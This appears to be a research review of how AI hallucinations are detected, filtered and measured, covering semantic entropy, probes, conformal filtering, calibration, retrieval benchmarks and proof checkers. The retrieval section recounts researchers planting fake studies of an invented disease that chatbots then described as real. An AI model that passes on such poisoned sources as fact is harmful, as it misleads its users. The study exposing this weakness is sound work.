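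In practice, the confidence numbers that models report may be too crude for a threshold to work. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that they cluster on the same few values for correct and incorrect answers, even after training aimed at calibration. If a model reports 90% confidence in most of its answers, right or wrong, no threshold can separate the two. The paper's alternative, CREDO, does not have the model write its confidence as a number in the text, so training can adjust the confidence directly. It had the best accuracy and calibration in the paper's own tests on mathematics and programming.

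Training a single model to follow any confidence threshold the user states has proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method, which put the threshold in the prompt, failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds, and proposes a new method meant to fix this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a similar result from Mohamadi and colleagues, in which a single model that was told the penalty responded only weakly to it, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well at high penalties. A developer could offer a cautious model for medicine and one that answers more freely for brainstorming, but each would need its own training.

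The habit of abstaining may not carry over to new subjects. A model trained to abstain on trivia may have learned to use a general signal of its own uncertainty, or only to recognise the kinds of trivia it usually gets wrong. Only the general signal would help with a question about drug interactions. GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions, which suggests that models have a usable signal, but the effects of wording suggest that they also rely on superficial cues. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by testing a model on subjects left out of its training and counting both the errors it avoids and the correct answers it withholds.

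## Experiments on telling when a model is making something up

To detect hallucinations, researchers look for a measurable difference between answers a model has learned and answers it makes up. They have examined how much a model's answers vary, its internal activity and the confidence it states. They usually report a detector's performance as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

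### Comparing answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. They ask the same question several times and have a second model group the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simpler version of the method, the semantic entropy is

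−Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. A fuller version also uses the probabilities that the model gave to its answers, and performs about equally well.

The cancer drug sotorasib targets a protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D. Suppose six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names EGFR. The entropy of these answers is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A system can abstain when the entropy is above a cut-off.

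Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer is true. The result was stable for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, though all of them are now old.

The grouping can go wrong. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful.

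More seriously, semantic entropy, like the answer-twice rule, misses errors that a model repeats. If all ten answers are the same falsehood, the entropy is 0, just as it is for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Other researchers look for signs that a model lacks the relevant information in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. They search for features, which are patterns of activation that tend to occur with a particular concept, and then strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the output changes.

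In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of him. When they ran it as a plain text predictor, without the chat format, it completed a sentence about his sport with "Pickleball".

The chat format appears to activate a group of "can't answer" features by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the first group and let the model answer. Anthropic called it counter-intuitive that Claude declines by default. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed these features.

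| Question to Claude 3.5 Haiku | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes gives a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" | Declines, if the change is large enough |

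Without any intervention, the model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, although the model could not recall his papers. The same effect may explain why models in the HalluHard experiment did worse on obscure real things than on invented ones.

The study shows that this mechanism exists, but not how many hallucinations it causes. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features a lot to get these effects. Their tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from the successes.

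In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. The same features separated known from unknown names of basketball players, films, songs and cities.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same change could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature from the weights made the model decline far less often. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

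Recognising a name is different from knowing the answer to a question about it. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict wrong answers directly. The best one they found in a small Gemma model predicted them with an AUC of only 0.73.

### Signals that fail to stop an answer

A model can answer a question even when its activations contain a sign that it does not know the answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights just before they began to reply. The researchers compared each model's score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

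Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the model's total. Those in the earlier layers build up a preference for answering, and those in later layers counteract it, often too weakly. Amplifying the earlier components tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the later ones had little effect on unwarranted answers, even at a thousandfold.

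Letting a separate classifier decide when to abstain worked better. The researchers trained it on the activations of these components. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference and reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It also worked on question sets it had not been trained on, and the researchers reproduced the gains in models with 27 to 35 billion weights.

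Other attempts to control a model through its signs of ignorance have failed. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes an activation pattern that perfectly separates fake from real names but pushes the model towards fabrication. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that changing the activations of seven models, each with at most 7 billion weights, along directions that detect hallucinations corrected none of the errors. The second result is less surprising, because no such change can supply a fact that the model never stored, though it might still make the model abstain.

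### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors from a model's activations. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using its activations after it had read the question but before it wrote anything. The models had 7 to 70 billion weights. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other factual subjects and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence, but they did worse on mathematics.

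Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, checked long answers while the model was writing them. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in model-written answers and label each as supported or not. They then trained a probe on these labels to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented item.

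On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, or 0.90 when the researchers also trained a small set of extra weights inside the model. A version of semantic entropy for long answers scored 0.71. The plain probe adds almost no computation, whereas semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers.

Obeso and colleagues' probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics, although they were trained only on names and similar items. They may have done better than the question-only probes because they could use the model's activations as it worked out its answer. Probes trained on one model detected hallucinations in text by other models.

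The labels contain many errors. When the researchers inserted known errors into text based on Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probe's AUC therefore measures agreement with imperfect labels. The method also targets invented items, so it may miss a false claim about real people and places.

Other studies found that such signals do not transfer well:

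- *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers across six fields of knowledge in five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The neurons associated with hallucination differed from field to field.
- *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked how activations change while a model reasons. This helped to predict errors in new categories of mathematics problem, but in five of seven models it gave no gain on a different set of problems.
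- *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a probe to predict how often OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would succeed. The correlation with its actual success fell from 0.58 to 0.40 when the model reasoned at greater length, although it solved more problems.

The last result matters most for current systems, because leading models now reason at length before they answer. Probes may also not be the best detector, since the models' output probabilities detected errors better than probes did in six of the seven models in *Detection Without Correction*.

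These probe studies used models with published weights, none larger than 70 billion parameters. Testing a probe on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra would require its developer's cooperation.

### Removing doubtful claims

All of these detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose it in a way that guarantees an error rate. Their method removes doubtful claims so that what remains of an answer is wholly correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate that the user will accept:

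1. Collect *n* questions like those that users will ask, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims and score each claim. The method that worked best has the model write five more answers and counts how many support the claim.
3. Have people check every claim. For each answer, record the highest score that any false claim received, or 0 if there were no false claims.
4. Sort these *n* numbers from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
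5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off.

Suppose people have checked nine answers, and the numbers from step 3 are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. For α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth number, 0.7. A tenth answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so with probability at least 80%, its highest-scoring false claim is at or below the cut-off and the method removes every false claim.

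At α = 0.1, the cut-off rises to 0.9. If a new answer contains five claims scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.4, three remain at α = 0.2 but only one at α = 0.1.

The guarantee requires the target α to be at least 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of checked answers. With nine checked answers, the strictest possible target is 0.1. A target of 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 inputs from each of three datasets. They checked the claims themselves and treated unverifiable ones as false. The figures in the table are approximate.

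| Task | Wholly correct before | Wholly correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google searches | 75% | 90% | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The last two rows correspond to α = 0.1. On mathematics, the method could reach 95% (α = 0.05) and still keep most of the claims. On biographies, it had to remove half of the claims to reach 80%, and it would have to remove more to reach 90%.

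Filtering can leave very little information. GPT-4's biography of the Japanese actor Katsunosuke Hori gave a birth date and named several of his roles. After filtering, it described him only as an actor and voice actor known for anime and video games. In one athlete's biography, filtering removed every claim and replaced the text with a statement of uncertainty, which counts as correct under the guarantee.

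The guarantee is also only an average over questions like those in the checked set. If half of the questions are easy and the model answers all of them correctly, it can meet a 90% guarantee while answering only 80% of the harder half correctly. A user who asks only hard questions would therefore get less than the promised reliability. The guarantee can also fail if users start asking different kinds of questions.

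Small sets of checked examples add further uncertainty. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, using one half to set the cut-off and the other to test it, and the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the splits.

Later researchers have tried to make the guarantee less dependent on the mix of questions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a version by Cherian and colleagues that covers subgroups of prompts separately. Each subgroup still needs enough checked examples.

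### Confidence stated in words

The simplest way to detect a made-up answer is to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence and report the calibration error, which is the average gap between that confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The table gives some results from *ConfidenceBench* (2026).

| Tested | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
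| One human tester | 71% | 5 points |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 17 points |

The best models came close to the human tester, and Claude Opus 4.6 had half the calibration error of Opus 4.5 with almost the same accuracy. However, one person is too small a sample to represent experts, and calibration on one test may not carry over to other work.

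*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logic proofs and found none well calibrated. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with average calibration errors of 12 to 13 points. Almost all the models were least reliable when they expressed high confidence, which is when users are most likely to trust them. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error below 1 point at the highest confidence level.

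A newer OpenAI model did much worse in another test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly calibrated on the ordinary version of the questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Rejecting the other five would remove only four of its 26 errors, along with one correct answer.

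The same overconfidence appears in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. If its estimates had been right, it would have settled at least 50 on average. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it settled, so its estimates could still help a mathematician decide which problems to try first.

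### How many errors remain

If 5% of a model's answers are wrong and a detector catches 90% of those errors, 0.5% of all answers, or 1 in 200, are still undetected errors. To reduce that to 1 in 10,000, the detector would have to catch 99.8% of the errors.

The share of errors a detector catches depends on the cut-off, so an AUC of 0.90 does not mean that it catches 90% of them. A stricter cut-off catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. The table gives a rough estimate of this trade-off, assuming that the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

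| AUC | Correct answers flagged when it catches 90% of errors | Correct answers flagged when it catches 99.8% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 56% | 96% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 86% |

If a detector has an AUC of 0.90 and 5 in every 100 answers are wrong, catching 90% of the errors means flagging about 28 correct answers along with 4 or 5 wrong ones. A system that abstained whenever its detector flagged an answer would withhold far more correct answers than wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the system could run a search instead. A false alarm would then use some extra time and computing, but the user could still get an answer.

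## Tests of answers written from sources

In AA-Omniscience, a model has to answer from its weights alone, but in other settings it can draw on web searches or documents the user supplies. Researchers who test these sourced answers check whether the source is real and whether the answer reports it faithfully.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval usually takes four steps:

1. The model, or a program around it, turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
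2. A search engine or database returns the pages that match best. Many databases match by meaning. They store each passage as a list of numbers, computed so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. The system picks the most relevant passages and puts them in the model's input along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from this input, usually with links or references.

The search may miss the right page because the query used the wrong words, as in the "MCP" example, or because the page is a PDF the system cannot open. The model then has to notice that the passages don't answer the question. If it doesn't, it may fill the gap from memory and cite a page that happens to be on the same subject.

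The page may also be wrong or out of date. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, uploaded two fake studies of an invented skin disease called "bixonimania" to a preprint server. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real within weeks, although the studies contained references to "Star Trek" and "The Simpsons". The short delay suggests the chatbots found the studies by searching, since developers seldom retrain a model that quickly. ChatGPT later answered that the disease was probably made up, but a few days later it described the disease as real again.

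Even with the right page in its input, the model may add something that the page does not contain. This kind of error compounds with failures to find a suitable page and with errors in the pages themselves. If a system finds a suitable page for 95% of questions, 98% of those pages are correct, and the model reports a correct page faithfully 95% of the time, all three go right for about 88% of questions.

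### How HalluHard checks an answer

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations that require sources. Its 950 opening questions comprise 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in programming. The medical questions come from clinical guidelines. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30.

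After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text of the answer.

In law, research and medicine, an automated pipeline extracts the claims that cite a source and checks up to five per answer. It searches the web and opens the full cited document where possible, including PDFs. A language model then checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

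HalluHard's standard is strict. In law, for example, a reference fails if its year or page number is wrong, and a claim fails on content if the source supports only part of it. HalluHard's rates are therefore higher than the share of claims that are plainly false.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the grader checks for invented packages, imports of things that don't exist, and calls that use functions or arguments the library doesn't have. A response with even one of these errors counts as a hallucination.

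To check the pipeline, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The pipeline's grades matched their joint verdict on 97% of references and 88% of content. Small differences between models may therefore be due to grading errors.

### What search changed

Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and all 200 in programming. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without search.

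| Field | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, mostly through large gains in research and medicine. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming.

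Fan and colleagues also report reference and content failures separately for the research questions. With search, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

These two kinds of failure overlap because a claim that cites a non-existent paper usually fails on content too. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that correctly cite a real source but include content it doesn't support.

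| Model, research questions | Reference fails | Reference correct, content unsupported | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6% | 46% | 47% |

When GPT-5.2 could search, it replaced most of its bad references with real ones, but the share of all its claims that misreported a real source hardly changed. Its faithfulness improved somewhat because it cited many more real sources, so the share of correctly cited claims with unsupported content fell from 66% to 49%.

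Fan and colleagues suggest that the type of source explains some of the difference between the two models. GPT-5.2 found research papers more often, and many of these are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from a search result. Claude cited encyclopaedic pages more often, and it could read these in full. An expert would often prefer the paper, so Claude's lower error rate may be partly due to choosing easier sources.

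More reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46% of claims without reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned longer also wrote more detailed answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

### Errors that return in later turns

Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine rose as the conversations went on. A model receives its own earlier replies each time it answers, and nothing marks which claims were false, so a reference it invented in the first turn can reappear in the third.

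Fan and colleagues counted how often this happened when models answered research questions without search. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references, or 20%. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%. Repeated references therefore probably explain little of the increase for Opus 4.5, although the count excludes false claims repeated without their reference. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because they tend to ask for more detail.

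Programming conversations showed the opposite trend. They usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing a single function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

### Legal research tools

Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from an earlier Stanford study, *Hallucination-free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI research tools sold to lawyers. These tools retrieve legal documents before they answer, but they still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested products from 2024, but it showed that access to a legal database does not by itself prevent hallucination.

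In the HalluHard results from early 2026, the failure rates were 33% for Opus 4.5 and 36% for GPT-5.2 with search. These figures are not comparable with the Stanford ones, because the Stanford researchers counted responses and Fan and colleagues counted claims. If each claim had a 33% chance of failing, a response with five independent claims would pass on all of them only about 14% of the time. By that measure, the newer models did much worse than the legal tools. HalluHard's stricter citation rules could explain part of the gap, as could its use of the open web instead of a legal database.

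### Summaries of supplied documents

Researchers can test a model without the search step by giving it a document and asking for a summary. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, argues in *Cut the Bull* that a model answering from search results is in effect summarising them, so its errors on supplied articles indicate how reliable it would be if the search always found accurate pages.

Vectara launched the current version of its hallucination leaderboard in late 2025, with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are complex, such as an extract from a microprocessor's reference manual. Vectara instructs the model to summarize each article using only its text, without inferring anything or adding outside knowledge, and to keep the summary to a fifth of the original length.

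Vectara's own detection program then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that the model declined to summarise, but Vectara reports those separately, and it ranked only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

At launch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with article length.

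In HalluHard, by contrast, more capable models hallucinated less. Vectara's ban on inference may explain part of the difference, because a model breaks the rules by adding a correct conclusion or background knowledge, even if a reader might find the addition useful and true.

The detector's errors also matter when rates are this low. Suppose 2% of a model's summaries contain an unsupported statement, and the detector catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the sound summaries. The published rate would be 6.5%, and about three quarters of the flagged summaries would be sound. Vectara has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations.

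FaithJudge, another automated grader, shows a language model errors that people have marked in other responses based on the same article. In *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), hallucination rates ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 12% and Grok 3 at 15%. These models are now old, but the results confirm that models can still make many errors when given the source.

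Google's FACTS benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks, including recall from memory, use of search, faithfulness to a supplied document, and answering questions about images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary of Google's paper, reports that the best models got facts wrong about a third of the time and that search tools helped. The overall score is a poor guide to faithfulness because it also includes the memory and image questions.

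### Long documents and missing facts

A user may ask about something the documents don't contain, such as a break clause in a lease that has none. The correct answer is that the clause is missing, but in a long document it can be hard to tell a missing fact from an overlooked one.

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced RIKER, a test that can automatically check answers written from sources. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as who leases which building, at what rent, and which clauses each lease contains or lacks. Templates then turn the database into documents. Because the right answers are known before the documents are created, a program can score responses without a human or AI judge. It can also generate a fresh set of documents, which prevents models from memorising the test.

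Some questions ask for a fact from one document. Others require the model to combine facts from several documents, such as adding up the monthly rent in all of one landlord's leases. A third kind asks about things that aren't in any of the documents.

Roig tested more than 30 models. Given 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 English words), the best models answered over 80% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell significantly at 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, lengths that many models nominally support. Questions that required combining documents were much harder than questions about a single document. Some models had hallucination rates above 70%.

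Some models that were good at finding facts still invented answers when there was nothing to find. A company that chose a model because it finds clauses well could therefore end up with one that also reports clauses that don't exist. Roig treats success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for real work, since real documents are less orderly than those made from templates.

More recent models do better on a similar task. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, tests models with questions about a metric missing from the target document, with material placed at the beginning, middle and end of a long input. On 204 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 97% and Claude Opus 4.8 81%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, which can work through a task in several steps.

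An error-free run of 204 answers shows only that the error rate is probably below about 1.5%. RIKER also includes questions that have answers, so a model cannot do well by always replying that something is missing.

### Invented references in the newest models

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), and report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references, although some other models still do.

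This was one of 50 widely cited findings that the two Stanford researchers retested on 20 models, which eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained by September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

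The finding on invented references is among those classed as expired, but it would qualify even if the rate had fallen only to a fifth of the original 55%, which is 11%, or about one reference in nine. The low rates in the newest models are stronger evidence of improvement. The findings on invented software packages and on hallucinations in specialised fields had weakened but not expired.

Queen and Zou published the analysis on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It had not been peer reviewed, according to *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, UA.News' summary of *Nature*'s coverage. Turner (2026) argues in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that the results would probably have been stale after months of review.

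Many people still use older models. De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, tested the versions of ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity that were free to use without an account in March 2026. They list the underlying models as GPT-4o for ChatGPT, Grok 2 for Grok and Llama 3 for Meta AI. They asked each chatbot in Italian for ten articles on each of three medical topics, and repeated every request three times.

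The chatbots supplied 190 references to articles, of which 128, or 67%, exactly matched a real one. The other third included some real articles, because a single wrong detail, such as the year, was enough to rule out an exact match. Results varied widely between chatbots. Grok supplied 71 exact matches for the 90 articles requested, and ChatGPT 46.

Models invent fewer references than they used to, but they still make content errors at a high rate in HalluHard. Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn paper titles more easily than details because titles appear in many places online, while the details often appear only in the full text. Search widens this difference because a results page is often enough to confirm that a paper exists, but the model has to open and understand the paper to report its findings correctly.

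HalluHard tested models from late 2025, so newer ones may also make fewer content errors. Queen and Zou's result on references does not show this, because a model that cites only real papers can still misreport their contents. As fake references disappear, checking that a cited paper exists will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Why published rates differ

Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to over 80%. LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics, is at the low end. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% on it for the GPT-5 family without search.

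| Test | Task | Unit counted | Grader | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Long answers on well-documented topics, without search | Claim | Language model with search | About 1% |
| Vectara | Summarising a supplied article | Summary | Trained detector | 3% to over 13% |
| FaithJudge | Responses based on supplied articles | Response | Language model with marked examples | 6% to 21% |
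| De Caro and colleagues | Finding medical articles with free chatbots | Reference | People | 33% not an exact match |
| HalluHard with search | Conversations on difficult questions | Claim, or response in programming | Language model that reads the sources | 30% to 38% |
| HalluHard without search | The same | The same | The same | 54% to 85% |

A model's hallucination rate can be several times higher if researchers count answers that contain errors rather than individual wrong claims. Suppose a model writes 100 answers with ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, spread over 30 answers. Its hallucination rate is 5% by claim and 30% by answer.

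The difficulty of the task matters even more. GPT-5 with reasoning hallucinated in 65% of cases on HalluHard without search, while GPT-5 models hallucinated in about 1% on LongFact, although both tests mainly count claims. HalluHard asks about details that appear in few places and requires the model to name an exact source from memory, so a true statement with a faulty citation counts as a hallucination.

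Grading errors limit how low a hallucination rate a test can measure. HalluHard's pipeline differed from the two students' joint verdict on 12% of content judgements, and the students disagreed with each other on 7.5%.

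## Systems that check an answer before giving it

A developer can let a model write freely and release only the answers that a verifier accepts. The verifier can be a program, another model or a person. The first model can make mistakes as long as the verifier catches them.

### How much a verifier removes

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's drafts is right, and that the verifier accepts right drafts with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. Then

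wrong share of released answers = (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If 80% of drafts are right (*p* = 0.8) and the verifier accepts 95% of right drafts (*a* = 0.95) and 5% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.05), then out of every 100 drafts the system releases 76 right answers and 1 wrong one, and withholds 4 right answers. The share of wrong answers falls from 20% of drafts to 1.3% of released answers. To get that share down to 1 in 10,000, the verifier could accept only about one wrong draft in 2,600.

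This assumes that the verifier is equally good at catching every kind of error. If the generator and the verifier learned the same falsehood in training, the verifier will probably accept it. In the second and third rows of the table, the verifier accepts 95% of the errors it shares with the generator and 5% of the others. In all rows, *a* is 0.95.

| Case | Right drafts per 100 | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Wrong share of released answers |
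|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 80 | 76 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Verifier shares a tenth of the errors | 80 | 76 | 2.8 | 3.6% |
| Verifier shares half of the errors | 80 | 76 | 10 | 12% |
| Harder questions, no shared errors | 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |

The last row uses the same verifier as the first, but most of its drafts are wrong, so accepting even a small share of the wrong ones lets many errors through.

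Letting the model retry after the verifier rejects an answer raises the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose a model always gets 80 questions right and can never answer the other 20. If the system allows ten attempts at each question, the verifier has a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer to any given one of those 20. The system then releases about 8 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so 9% are wrong, compared with 1.3% when it allows only one attempt. Unlimited attempts are safe only if the verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer.

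### How a proof assistant checks a proof

The verifier that comes closest to this is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The most prominent one today is Lean, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from a shared library.
2. A person or an AI model writes a proof. Lean expands it into very small steps, each of which applies a logical rule to axioms, definitions or results already proved.
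3. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. If a step derives B from "A" and "if A then B", for example, the kernel checks that both premises are in place and match exactly.
4. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

Each rule in a proof checker derives only true statements from true statements, so a theorem whose proof passes the check must follow from the axioms. This holds whether a professor wrote the proof or a model found it after a million guesses.

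The kernel could have a bug, and Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Authors can also cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or by using the keyword "sorry", which leaves a gap in the proof, so checkers have to look for both. In a forum discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), one user recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain for verified proofs, others immediately found ways to cheat it.

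A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows what a careful check involves. Anthropic reports that the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, rests on three standard axioms, and went through two independent external checkers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a swarm of AI agents produced it in 11 days, and by November 2026 Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours. The article also reports that the start-up Axiom Math found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups.

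In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to read. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

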